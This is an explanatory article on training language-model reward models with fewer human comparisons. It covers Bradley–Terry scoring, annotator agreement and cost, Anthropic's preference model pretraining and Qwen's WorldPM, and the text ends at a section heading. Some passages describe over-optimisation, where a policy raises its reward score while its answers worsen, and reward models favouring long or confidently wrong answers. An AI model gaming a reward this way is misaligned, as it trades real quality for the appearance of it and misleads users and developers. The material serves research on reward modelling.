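# Training language models on human preferences with fewer labels

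## How human comparisons train a language model, and why they run short

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements about which of two responses is better. In an earlier stage called pretraining, developers train the model on an enormous body of writing to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from everything before it. The pretrained model can continue almost any document, but a plausible continuation is often a poor answer. For example, it may respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. RLHF supplies a signal about which answers people want.

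People mostly compare answers rather than write them, which is easier. Someone who could not draft a good legal summary can often still tell which of two is better. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists this among the advantages of such feedback over demonstrations. But each comparison takes a person's time and, on reasonable assumptions, provides only about a third of a bit of information.

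### From a choice to a trained model

Most later work follows the recipe for InstructGPT, an OpenAI model built on the company's earlier GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes its three steps. First, about 40 contractors wrote good answers to some 13,000 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. Next, for each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked several responses from the model. The researchers used the rankings to train a reward model (called a preference model in some papers), a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, higher for the responses people preferred. In the last step, the fine-tuned language model, now called the policy, wrote responses to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm named PPO made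 high-scoring responses more probable. Labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

In that last step, the reward model replaces the contractors and can score as many responses as the available computing power allows. Everything the policy learns about human preferences at this stage therefore comes from the comparisons used to train the reward model. Because the reward model is imperfect, a policy trained too hard against it can raise its score while its answers get worse (over-optimisation). To limit this, OpenAI subtracted a penalty from the score for drifting too far from the fine-tuned model.

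A reward model can also be used with less effort, without changing the policy. This method, called best-of-N, samples N responses to a prompt, scores them all, and keeps the highest-scoring one. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) mentions such filtering as the simpler alternative to full RLHF.

### The Bradley–Terry model

A judge gives a choice, and a reward model needs scores. The usual bridge is a ranking model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, state it for language models. Write r(x, A) for the score of response A to prompt x. Then

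P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ, the logistic function, turns any gap between two scores into a probability. Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4. The gap is 0.8, σ(0.8) is about 0.69, and so the prediction is that 69 judges in 100 would pick A. Training minimises the average of

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

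over all the comparisons. If the judge picks A, the loss is 0.37; if the judge picks B, it is 1.17. The push on the two scores is proportional to the probability that the model had given to the outcome that did not happen, which is 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second. A surprising choice thus moves the scores more than twice as far as an expected one. By the same rule, a comparison whose result the reward model already predicts with near certainty teaches it almost nothing, though the judge charges the same for it.

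The predicted preference between two answers depends only on the difference between their scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same prediction as 1.2 and 0.4, so the comparisons don't determine where zero lies. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting all scores so that the contractors' own written answers averaged zero.

Contractors ranked between four and nine responses at a time. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons, but these overlap heavily. Nine items have 9! possible orders, so a full ranking carries at most 18.5 bits, about half of what 36 unrelated yes-or-no answers could carry. When the researchers shuffled all the comparisons together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they had to keep each prompt's comparisons together in training. The overlap also makes label counts ambiguous, since a dataset of 36,000 comparisons may hold 36,000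 separate judgements or 1,000 rankings of nine responses.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the separate reward model. Chen and colleagues derive it from the goal of the last RLHF step, which is to maximise the average reward minus β times the policy's divergence from a reference model π_ref, usually the fine-tuned model the policy started from. The optimal policy is π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Solving for the reward gives β · log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one subtracts the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so one can put the log-ratios straight into the Bradley–Terry loss and train the policy directly on the comparisons. DPO removes the need for a reward network and a reinforcement learning run, but it does not by itself reduce the number of labels needed because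 it uses the same comparisons.

### What a comparison costs

A human comparison costs from a few cents to roughly a hundred dollars. Near the low end, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on building a large comparison dataset, estimates $0.10 to $0.70 per annotated pair, for ten seconds to five minutes of work. A team of fewer than 20 trained annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 comparisons a week, a pace at which 10,000 take between three and five weeks. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates $1.30 in labour alone for a crowdworker's comparison, based on a 2022 collection effort that paid its workers at least $60,000.

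Longer and harder responses take more time to compare, and the informative comparisons tend to be the slow ones. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recruited 16 people with at least a master's degree to compare long research reports. They encouraged them to spend 10 to 15 minutes on each pair and capped them at 30 pairs a day. At least three experts judged each of the 5,651 pairs, which comes to roughly 17,000 judgements and, at the recommended pace, between 2,800 and 4,200 hours of reading. The researchers deliberately kept only the two best reports for each query, because comparing a strong report with an obviously weak one teaches little about fine distinctions.

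Some comparisons need a professional to judge them. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters have advertised that rate to attorneys. At that rate, a lawyer who spent 10 to 15 minutes on a pair would cost $67 to $100 per judgement, not including a second opinion.

### What a comparison is worth

People often disagree about which of two outputs is better. The labellers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate group did so 77.3% of the time. In OpenAI's earlier work on summarisation, in 2020, researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Agreement is no higher on the whole in newer work. The experts whom Lv and colleagues hired agreed on 71.4% of pairs, with more agreement on law than on the arts. *TaP* (2025), a paper on generating comparisons automatically, reports close to 80%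 agreement between human annotators on a sample of 300, though they could also declare a tie.

An agreement rate translates into an error rate if one accepts a simple picture: each pair has a right answer, and two labellers miss it independently, each with probability e. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = (1 − e)² + e².

Setting this to 0.73 gives e ≈ 0.16. A noiseless answer to a two-way question carries one bit, but an answer that is wrong 16% of the time carries only 1 − H(0.16) ≈ 0.36 bits, where H(e) = −e·log₂(e) − (1 − e)·log₂(1 − e) measures the uncertainty due to noise. The table shows the same calculation for several datasets. Banerjee and colleagues quote the 63% figure for Anthropic's data.

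| Labellers | Agreement | Implied error each | Bits per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI researchers, summaries, 2020 | 73% | 16% | 0.36 |
| InstructGPT, training labellers, 2022 | 72.6% | 16% | 0.36 |
| InstructGPT, separate group, 2022 | 77.3% | 13% | 0.44 |
| Anthropic helpfulness data, 2022 | 63% | 25% | 0.20 |
| Experts on research reports, 2026 | 71.4% | 17% | 0.34 |

A drop in agreement from 73% to 63% nearly halves the information a label provides. These amounts are upper limits, which apply when the reward model initially gives each response an equal chance of being better. If it already gives one response a well-calibrated 90% chance, a label with a 16% error rate adds only about 0.14 bits.

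The same arithmetic applies to collecting several judgements per pair. With the experts' 17% error rate, a majority vote of three is wrong about 8% of the time and carries roughly 0.60 bits, while single judgements on three different pairs carry about 1.0 bits in total. Repeated labelling makes sense for a test set, where accurate labels matter, but for training it is often better to label more pairs once each.

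The simple picture's weak point is its assumption that labellers' errors are independent. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that fluent wrong answers and long answers attract many judges at once. If two labellers both choose a worse answer because it is longer, they agree but are both wrong, so agreement overstates accuracy. The textbook also separates mistakes from real differences of taste. One user may like a detailed answer that another finds too long, and neither has made an error. When tastes differ this way, part of the 16% is not error, though it still makes the signal noisier for a reward model that must give each response one score.

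People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged pairs of answers to their own past queries, then judged the same pairs again three days later. They favoured the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68%). The rate was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. The sample is tiny, but the pattern fits Bradley–Terry, which predicts less stable choices when scores are close. For the pair scored 1.2 and 0.4 above, it predicts that two independent judges would agree only 57% of the time.

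Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, go further and question whether annotators always have a preference to measure. One annotator in their data rated the same exchange, "Hello" answered by a stock greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. The inconsistency also leaned in one direction, which is a bigger problem for the arithmetic because more labels average out random noise but not bias. The less consistent annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower than the others, and removing the most inconsistent changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. These are ratings, mostly on sensitive subjects, and the researchers acknowledge that choices between two clearly unequal responses are probably more reliable. Still, 0.36 bits seems too high for value-laden questions.

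Disagreement also limits how accurate a reward model can appear, and the limit depends on where the disagreement comes from. Lv and colleagues treat their 71.4% agreement rate as a practical ceiling for any model that learns from their labels. That holds if labelers choose at random on some pairs and agree perfectly on the rest. If errors are spread evenly over all pairs, a perfect model would match the majority vote about 92% of the time at the same agreement rate. The truth is presumably in between, so a reward model with 70% accuracy may be close to its limit or far below it.

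### Two measures of label efficiency

Label efficiency is how few human comparisons a method needs to reach a given performance. Papers measure it in two ways and often switch between them. In the first, researchers fix the performance and count the labels needed to match a baseline. The formal version of this in statistics is sample complexity, which Chen and colleagues define as the smallest number of samples that guarantees, with high probability, an error below a set threshold. In the second, researchers fix the number of labels and measure the gain in accuracy, as Askell and colleagues did at 500 and at 5,000 pairs.

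The same result can look very different when reported as labels saved rather than as points of win rate gained. Banerjee and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model, on increasing numbers of human comparisons between summaries and recorded how often an AI judge preferred the model's summaries to reference ones. Before this training, the model won 41% of the time. Its win rate fell to 28% with 769 comparisons, and it needed about 6,000 to return to 41%. It reached 52% with 10,000 and 53% with 12,000. Each extra point took around 270 labels between 3,000 and 6,000 comparisons, but 2,000 labels between 10,000 and 12,000, if that last point was not just noise. The inventors of a new method that adds one point could therefore claim to save 270 labels or 2,000, depending on where along the curve they tested it. It helps to check the shape of the curve behind a claim such as "ten times fewer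 labels", and to check how many extra labels would have produced a gain reported in points.

### Where a saving can come from

A reward model can learn from few labels because it starts from a language model. At 0.36 bits each, 100,000 comparisons hold about 36,000 bits, or 4.5 kilobytes. That is less than two pages of plain text, far too little to teach a network English. Ouyang and colleagues took their fine-tuned GPT-3, removed the final layer, which turns internal features into next-token predictions, and trained the network to output a single score. The comparisons were needed only to identify which of the network's existing features people care about. Some of those features are close to preferences from the start. In an example from Kaufmann and colleagues, a model that learns to complete a sentence about Frank, who was mad that his robot vacuum broke the vase, also learns that people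 dislike breakage. Starting from a language model already saves a very large number of labels, and it is the baseline for every method that follows, so any saving a method claims must be in addition to this one.

Kaufmann and colleagues sort the ways to learn from fewer labels into three groups: using prior data, using the available data more efficiently, and gathering better data. Their survey leans towards robots and games, so for language models it helps to change the groups slightly and consider four ways to reduce labelling.

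The first category is prior data, which are judgements people made for some other purpose. Votes on forum posts are a kind of comparison, as are labels collected for another task, language or group of users. The survey also includes in this category teaching a network the relevant features before training it to predict preferences.

Unlabelled data is even more plentiful. A partly trained reward model can predict which response a person would prefer in pairs that no one has judged, then train on its most confident predictions. These predictions contain no new human judgement, so any gain has to come from applying the existing judgements to more examples.

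Under the Bradley–Terry loss, a comparison teaches the reward model little if the model could have predicted the answer. Choosing comparisons more carefully can reduce this waste, but it is hard to find pairs where the reward model is uncertain and the human judge is not. If two responses are nearly identical, for example, both will be uncertain.

The last option is to use a language model as the annotator. The survey classes language models as a source of rewards under prior data, since their information about human preferences comes from pretraining. They fit better under a separate heading, because a machine judge has its own price and its own errors. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that a synthetic comparison on helpfulness costs about one cent, including the cost of generating the responses, so one human judgement costs as much as 130 synthetic ones. The error rate is harder to estimate.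 *TaP* reports that language models agree with one another more than 90% of the time. The formula for human labellers would give an error rate of about 5%, but it assumes independent errors, which are unlikely in models trained on much the same text.

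## Preference model pretraining at Anthropic, 2021–2022

Preference model pretraining (PMP), which Askell and colleagues introduced at the AI company Anthropic in 2021, is the best-known way of using prior data to train a reward model. Visitors to public websites had already expressed millions of preferences about pieces of writing, while a set of careful judgements on one task might contain only a few thousand. PMP trains the reward model on the larger set of comparisons first, then on the smaller one.

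The full procedure has three stages. The first is ordinary language model pretraining, on 400 billion tokens of mostly web text and books. In the second stage, PMP, the model learns to score texts by training on millions of comparisons that cost nothing to label. The third stage fine-tunes it on thousands or tens of thousands of comparisons for the target task. The second and third stages both use the Bradley–Terry loss. The learning rate is a tenth of its language-pretraining value in the second stage and a hundredth of that value in the third. The researchers ran the procedure on seven models, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

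### From votes and edits to comparisons

Most of the training pairs, 5.8 million of them, came from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The researchers gave each answer a score of log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, and added a point if the person who asked had accepted the answer. Answers with negative votes got −1. They then drew two answers to the same question with different scores and labeled the higher-scoring one better. Answers with 15 and 20 upvotes both score 4, so they can't form a pair, while an answer with 40 upvotes scores 5 and would be labeled better than either. The rounding removes many near-ties, and acceptance counts about as much as doubling the votes.

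Reddit supplied another 1.1 million pairs. Each pair is two copies of a discussion that differ only in the last comment, and the copy whose last comment had more upvotes counts as better. The researchers kept about 50 forums they considered high-quality. They left out AmItheAsshole, where users judge one another's conduct, because it overlaps with one of their test sets.

The 1.4 million Wikipedia pairs come from edits that undo suspected vandalism, not from votes. Each pair consists of a section before and after such an edit, taken from the page history, and the restored version counts as better. The three sources together provide 8.3 million pairs, 70% of them from Stack Exchange. None of the pairs concern an AI assistant, so the method relies on good forum answers sharing some qualities with other good texts.

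### Binarisation

The researchers rewrote every pair before training on it, a step they called binarisation. Suppose answer A beat answer B. They dropped the comparison "A over B" and put two new ones in its place:

- GOOD:A over BAD:A
- BAD:B over GOOD:B

GOOD and BAD are words placed in front of the answer. The first comparison trains the reward model to score answer A higher with GOOD than with BAD, and the second trains it to score answer B higher with BAD than with GOOD. Because each original pair yields two comparisons, the number of pairs doubles, to about 16.6 million for the mixture.

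This change alters what the model can learn from the loss. In "GOOD:A over BAD:A", both sides contain the same answer, so any part of the score that depends on A alone cancels out of the difference, leaving only the fit between answer and tag. To judge that fit, the model still has to recognise the signs of a good answer, but the loss doesn't push it to score A above B. Training on the original pair does, which builds the forum's ordering into the scores.

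Binarised pretraining transferred better than ranked pretraining. Averaged over the fine-tuning tasks, its accuracy was about 5 points higher after 500 comparisons and about 2 points higher after 5,000, though the difference varied a lot between tasks. These figures do not measure the gain over using no PMP.

The result surprised some of the researchers. They suggested that a model which has learned one ranking may have to "unscramble" it before it can learn another, and that a model which has only learned to tell good from bad has less to unlearn. For instance, a programming forum might rank terse answers first, while the people judging summaries prefer fuller ones.

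The researchers tested preference model pretraining on artificial data. They randomly ranked all 676 two-letter combinations of capital letters, such as AC and PQ, and the model would later have to learn this ranking from comparisons. Before that step, they pretrained separate models on corrupted versions of the ranking, made by swapping randomly chosen combinations 10, 40, 160 or 640 times. Ten swaps displace about 3% of the combinations, and 640 displace about 85%. Another model learned only that the top half of the ranking was GOOD and the bottom half BAD.

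The more swaps there were in the pretraining order, the more comparisons the model needed afterwards to learn the true order. Beyond a certain number of swaps, pretraining was worse than no pretraining. The model with binary labels learned roughly as efficiently as the one pretrained on the 40-swap order, in which about 11% of the symbols are out of place.

This supports only half of the explanation: it shows that a wrong ranking can do harm. But the researchers took the binary labels from the true order, which the model later learned, while the comparison models started from corrupted orders. The experiment didn't include a fair test, which would derive binary labels from a scrambled order and check whether they transfer better than the scrambled ranking itself.

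The format of the fine-tuning data may also explain the 5 points. Four of the seven fine-tuning tasks involve choosing the correct label for a text, and the researchers turned each example into a comparison between the text with the right label and the same text with the wrong one. Binarised pairs have nearly the same format, so a model pretrained on them has already trained on similar comparisons. *WorldPM*, a much larger successor by Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), trained on plain ranked pairs without the tags.

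### Two additions to the training

Comparisons alone turned out to be a poor way to pretrain a reward model. Askell and colleagues added a second term to the loss, with equal weight:

total loss = preference loss + language-modelling loss on the preferred text

The second term is the usual language-modelling loss, which penalizes the model for failing to predict the next token. To test its effect, the researchers pretrained models on the Reddit pairs with each term alone and with both, then fine-tuned them on summaries and on a test of common sense. The preference loss alone helped when there were very few fine-tuning comparisons, but with more comparisons the model did worse than one that had skipped PMP. The language-modelling loss alone made almost no difference, as expected, since it only added a little more of the training the model had already had. Using both losses together helped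 consistently.

The researchers suspect that a model trained only to predict votes picks up shallow cues, such as length or the frequency of certain words, and that training it to predict the text as well helps it retain richer features. If they are right, the vote-based comparisons are risky, because millions of votes give a model ample opportunity to learn to favor long answers. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) later used a similar remedy, in which text-generation losses constrain the reward model's internal features while it trains on preferences.

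The other addition was a special token at the end of every text, from which the model computes its score. The token shows that the text is complete, which matters because another word or two could reverse a statement's meaning. It raised accuracy with and without PMP, so a fair test of PMP has to include it in the baseline too, as the researchers did.

### Gains at 500 and 5,000 comparisons

One of the seven fine-tuning tasks used the pairs of summaries that OpenAI's labellers had judged in 2020. Another was HellaSwag, the common-sense test mentioned above, in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of a described event. The other five came from a collection called Ethics. In four of these, the model gives a verdict, such as whether an action is morally acceptable or whether a character shows a given trait. In the fifth, it judges which of two scenarios is more pleasant for the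 person in it.

With 500 comparisons, preference model pretraining (PMP) on the mixture clearly improved models above roughly 1 billion parameters but did not improve smaller ones. With 5,000, the large models still improved, but by less. The researchers report that PMP helped the 52-billion-parameter model mostly below about 10,000 comparisons, though it often raised final accuracy too. They present these results as curves and do not say how many labels PMP saves.

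The gain from pretraining would be expected to shrink as human labels accumulate if the forum data and the labels carry some of the same information. The dependence on model size is harder to explain. The 52-billion-parameter model transferred better than any smaller model, even though it did worse on the forum data than the trend from smaller models implied, so how well a model learned that data does not fully explain how well it transferred. The pretraining data also did not need to resemble the task, since Stack Exchange alone helped with summaries. Combining two summary judges, one pretrained on Reddit and one on Stack Exchange, added only about half a point, which suggests that they had learned much the same thing from the two sources.

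The baseline in these experiments may have been weak. On summaries and HellaSwag, the researchers made a single pass through the data in batches of 32, at a hundredth of the original learning rate, so a model had taken only about 16 training steps after 500 comparisons. A model with PMP could already produce a sensible score at the first step, while a model without it had to learn to score from nothing. Someone with only 500 labels could go over them several times or take larger steps, and might recover part of the difference without more labels. The curves show that PMP makes learning faster, but they don't show how much more a reward model can eventually learn from the same 500 labels, which determines the cost of labelling.

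The averages also mix different kinds of accuracy. On three of the Ethics tasks, a model got credit for a group of related examples only if it got every one right, which magnifies improvements. If errors were independent, raising accuracy on single examples from 80% to 85% would raise the score on groups of four from 41% to 52%. A 5-point gain averaged over all seven tasks is therefore not equivalent to a 5-point gain in accuracy at predicting which response a person prefers.

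None of the seven tasks uses conversations with an assistant. The summarization task comes closest, because trained people compared two summaries of the same text, and models wrote many of the summaries. The Ethics tasks make up five-sevenths of the average, and for four of them the dataset sets the right answers in advance. Predicting those answers differs from predicting which of two helpful replies a user would choose.

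The test examples also came from the same sources as the fine-tuning examples. For the summaries, the researchers shuffled one dataset and split it into 64,000 training pairs and 29,000 test pairs. Wang and colleagues criticise the early work for this. Such a test measures how quickly a model learns the habits of one group of annotators on one kind of text. In RLHF, the reward model must also score responses unlike any the annotators saw, because the policy's outputs change as it trains. The Ethics collection includes harder test sets alongside the standard ones, but they cover the same five tasks. The researchers also did not train a policy against any of the resulting reward models.

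### Human text against model text

Votes exist only for certain kinds of writing, so Askell and colleagues tried a way of making comparisons that could work without them. They fine-tuned a language model of about 3 billion parameters to imitate the better texts in the Reddit data. Then they kept the better text in each pair and replaced the worse one with a sample from this model, assuming that the human text was better. In principle, any good passage of human writing could be paired with a model sample in this way.

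These pairs transferred much better than the original Reddit pairs to HellaSwag and somewhat better to the summaries, but results on Ethics were mixed. The researchers suspected that this was because every wrong answer in HellaSwag is machine-written, as are many of the summaries, whereas people wrote the Ethics examples. A model that has learned to detect machine-written text can reject the wrong HellaSwag answers without evaluating whether they make sense. This shortcut is of little use to an assistant's reward model, which normally has to choose between two machine-written responses. The experiment shows that researchers can create comparisons without votes, but HellaSwag is a very poor test of how useful those comparisons are.

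### PMP in a working assistant

Anthropic soon used PMP to build an assistant, as Bai, Jones and colleagues describe in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Crowdworkers held written conversations with a model and saw two responses at each turn. In the helpfulness task, they chose the more helpful response. In the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful response, which the researchers treated as the worse of the two. This produced about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness.

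Anthropic's researchers put every reward model through preference model pretraining on data from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia before training it on human comparisons. They then trained policies against the reward models with PPO, the algorithm used for InstructGPT. For about five weeks, they updated the reward models and policies roughly once a week, using fresh comparisons of the latest policies' responses. Crowdworkers preferred the final assistant's responses to those of professional writers about 57% of the time.

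The assistant shows that a training recipe that includes PMP can work, but it is weak evidence that PMP was needed. The 162,000 comparisons are more than 30 times the 5,000 at which the earlier gain from PMP had already shrunk. The researchers also applied PMP to reward models as small as 13 million parameters, well below the size at which it had helped before. They report no reward model trained without PMP, so the paper doesn't show how many comparisons PMP saved, if any.

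One can at least work out what a saving would be worth. For reward models trained on helpfulness alone, Bai and colleagues fitted the formula

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 · log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 · log(D / 80,000),

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of comparisons. Doubling the comparisons adds about as much as quadrupling the size of the model. If the logarithms are natural, it adds one percentage point. A method that contributed a single extra point at 80,000 comparisons would therefore do the work of 80,000 more, or about $104,000 of labour at the $1.30 apiece that Banerjee and colleagues estimate. PMP could be well worth having at this scale even if its effect were too small to notice on a plot. But the formula describes models that had all been through PMP, and it can't reveal whether they owed it a point.

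PMP did not prevent some confident mistakes. The largest reward model was right on 86% of about 200 test comparisons written by Anthropic staff, but it was confidently wrong on three. In all three, the better response admitted ignorance and the worse one was thorough, well written and misleading. On a question about how American presidential elections work, the model scored a fluent explanation with the wrong number of electors far above a response that said it did not know. Bai and colleagues suggest that these errors arose because the training comparisons contained only model-written responses. The crowdworkers' comparisons did, but PMP had already trained the model on millions of texts written by people. Forum votes may have encouraged the error, since answers that say "I don't know" seldom attract upvotes, though the researchers did not test this.

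Other developers adopted the two-step training but used different data. The reward model in *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* (2024) was first trained on public preference datasets instead of forum votes, and its developers kept only the datasets that gave good results on their own tests. "Pretraining" here means learning from comparisons that others had already paid for or generated.

Alibaba's *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) gives more informative figures. It lists the reward model's accuracy after PMP alone and again after fine-tuning on human judgements of Qwen's responses.

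| Test comparisons | After PMP | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen responses, before RLHF | 62.7% | 74.8% |
| Qwen responses, including RLHF models | 61.6% | 69.7% |
| Anthropic helpfulness, base set | 76.5% | 74.0% |
| Anthropic helpfulness, online set | 65.4% | 64.6% |
| OpenAI summaries | 69.6% | 70.0% |

The human labels improved the model by 12 and 8 points on Qwen's own responses, where PMP alone got only 62 or 63% of pairs right and guessing would get 50%. Elsewhere they made almost no difference, apart from a small loss on Anthropic's data. The developers describe the public sets as unlike the training data, but they don't list what went into PMP, so some overlap is possible. They also give no figures for a model that skipped PMP. Still, the table suggests that cheap comparisons can teach a fairly general sense of quality, while expensive ones teach what a particular group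 of annotators wants from a particular model.

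## Fifteen million forum votes: WorldPM

Anthropic's experiments showed that forum votes can speed up a reward model's later training, but they did not show what happens as the number of votes grows. In 2025, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University tested this with about 15 million pairs of Stack Exchange answers. They trained versions of the Qwen2.5 language model with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters and called the result WorldPM, short for world preference modelling.

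WorldPM tests whether preference learning follows a scaling law. In language-model pretraining, the loss L falls roughly as a power law, L = c · D^(−α), where D is the amount of data and c and α are constants. Each doubling of D multiplies the loss by the same factor, 2^(−α), so developers can use small runs to forecast the loss of a larger one. If preference learning followed the same rule, more votes would reliably produce a better reward model.

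The recipe is simpler than Anthropic's. An answer's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes, plus one if the person who asked accepted it. Two answers to the same question form a pair if their scores differ. Training minimises only the Bradley–Terry loss, without GOOD and BAD tags or a language-modelling term, and uses each pair once.

### Which votes transfer

To choose a source, the researchers took 800,000 pairs each from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Quora, another question-and-answer site, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each set. They then tested the models on comparisons between AI responses, including some from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous models. The Stack Exchange model agreed with the visitors 62.8% of the time, the Quora model 60.2% and the Reddit model 55.1%. On RewardBench, a standard set of test pairs for reward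 models, the Stack Exchange model scored 84.4%, the Quora model 69.0% and the Reddit model 77.0%. ArmoRM, an existing open reward model, scored 60.2% on the Arena votes and 89.8% on RewardBench, so the model trained on Stack Exchange's votes on technical questions came close to a purpose-built reward model.

The subject of the questions hardly affected the scores. A model trained only on the mathematics board scored 62.9% on the Arena votes and 83.3% on RewardBench. Mathematics and programming make up most of Stack Exchange, so the mathematics board has much in common with the full set. A model trained on the more than 170 remaining boards is a better check, and it scored almost the same (62.7% and 85.7%).

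Pairs with close votes were also about as useful as pairs with wide margins. Pairs separated by one or two votes gave 63.1% on the Arena votes, and pairs separated by eleven or more gave 62.5%. Wide margins did 5 points better on RewardBench and 4 points worse on RM-Bench, a similar collection. Anthropic's rounding of vote counts removed many near-ties, so it may have discarded usable data.

The Qwen researchers also tried to clean the votes. They scored every pair with an existing 72-billion-parameter reward model and dropped those it ranked differently from the voters. This raised the Quora model's RewardBench score from 69.0% to 85.4%, but raised the Stack Exchange model's only from 84.4% to 84.9%. Models trained on the dropped pairs alone scored only 16% to 20% on RewardBench, so reversing their answers would give 80% to 84%, close to the result from the kept pairs.

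Wang and colleagues conclude that filtering imposes the filter's preferences, and that researchers should treat the contradictory votes as genuine preferences rather than noise. The experiment supports only the first conclusion. Even if every vote were random, the kept pairs would all agree with the filter and the dropped pairs would all contradict it, so training on the two sets would still produce mirror-image results. The good results without filtering are better evidence that the votes carry information.

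### Three scaling patterns

During the full training run, the researchers tracked the loss on twelve sets of test comparisons. In the three adversarial sets, the worse response looks good but contains a planted factual error, drifts off the topic or leaves something out. The loss on these sets fell as a power law for all three model sizes as the number of training votes increased.

Six objective tests have checkable answers, such as working code, a correct solution to a mathematics problem or an instruction followed exactly. The 1.5-billion-parameter model did not improve on any of them. The 7-billion model improved slightly on a coding test and on instruction following, but got worse on harder tests, including one of graduate-level science questions. The 72-billion model improved on all six. The researchers call this emergence, meaning an ability that appears only in larger models. But with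 only three sizes, and a tenfold gap between the larger two, it is unclear whether the ability appears suddenly or gradually.

The subjective tests treat opinions as the right answers: the Arena votes, ratings by trained annotators in a dataset called HelpSteer2, and judgements by OpenAI's GPT-4. On these tests, the loss soon levelled off or rose for models of every size, and the 72-billion-parameter model did no better than the 7-billion one.

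Late in the largest run, after about 12.6 million pairs, the training loss dropped suddenly while the gradients spiked. Wang and colleagues call this a "moment of epiphany" and suggest that the model had found a more general representation of preference. One event in one run is weak evidence for this, particularly since they later found substantial fine-tuning gains after only 5 million pairs.

### Length, formatting and the flat curves

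The WorldPM paper attributes the subjective result to style. Many judges favour long, heavily formatted answers, and a reward model early in its training also scores such answers higher. As WorldPM trained on more votes, it relied less on length, which may have reduced its agreement with judges who still favoured long answers.

*WorldPM* gives good evidence that the model relied less on length as it trained. On held-out Stack Exchange pairs where the longer answer had won, the model was right 82% of the time almost from the start. Where the shorter answer had won, it began at 57% and improved slowly throughout training, without getting worse on the other group. Its choices depended on length more than the voters' did, though the gap shrank with more data and larger models. Other reward models share this weakness. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), a set of surface features had an average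 correlation of +0.36 with reward models' preferences and −0.12 with people's.

The change also appeared in best-of-N sampling, where WorldPM chose one of 256 responses to each prompt. The chosen responses got shorter as training went on. The researchers scored these choices on two public benchmarks that use an AI judge. On Arena Hard, where the judge's instructions favor concise answers, the 72-billion-parameter model's scores kept improving until about 10 million training pairs. On Alpaca Eval, where the instructions are only to pick the best output from a human perspective, its scores peaked at 0.6 million.

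To separate style from content, the researchers replaced the usual difference in scores with

R = α · [r(x, A) − r(x, B)] + β · Z.

Z holds four style differences between the two responses: length, and the numbers of lists, headers and bold passages. WorldPM fits the weights α and β to each test's own labels. If voters like long answers, β accounts for that, and ignoring length no longer lowers a reward model's score.

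This adjustment helped more as WorldPM grew and trained longer, as the style explanation predicts. With it, the 72-billion-parameter model beat the 7-billion one on the Arena votes, though not quite on GPT-4's judgements. But the loss still did not fall with more training data, which the researchers leave as an open question. HelpSteer2 is a bigger problem for their explanation, because the loss didn't fall on that test either, even though controlling for style changed almost nothing.

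Style could include more than the four features. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also counts paragraph breaks and exclamation marks. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that reward models respond to the recognisable style of particular language models. That sensitivity accounted for about 1% of the variation in reward rankings on average, but 4% to 16% for some reward models. Neither effect looks large enough to flatten three curves.

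Qwen's *WorldPM-72B*, the page for the released model, offers a broader explanation: a subjective verdict averages many qualities, and WorldPM gets better at some and worse at others. This may be true, but without separate measurements of those qualities, it could explain almost any flat curve.

Some of the test labels are bad. In one Arena example, a user asked whether a + c must divide b + d whenever a divides b and c divides d. The voter preferred a false proof that it must. WorldPM scored that proof −1.84 and a response with a correct counterexample 0.76, which the test counts as an error. Still, bad labels can't explain why WorldPM stopped improving where it did. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports 70.6% on the Arena votes for an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on 26 million curated comparisons. The 7-billion model trained on 800,000 Stack Exchange pairs got 62.8%, so there was still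 much to learn about these voters' preferences.

### Fine-tuning on 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 comparisons

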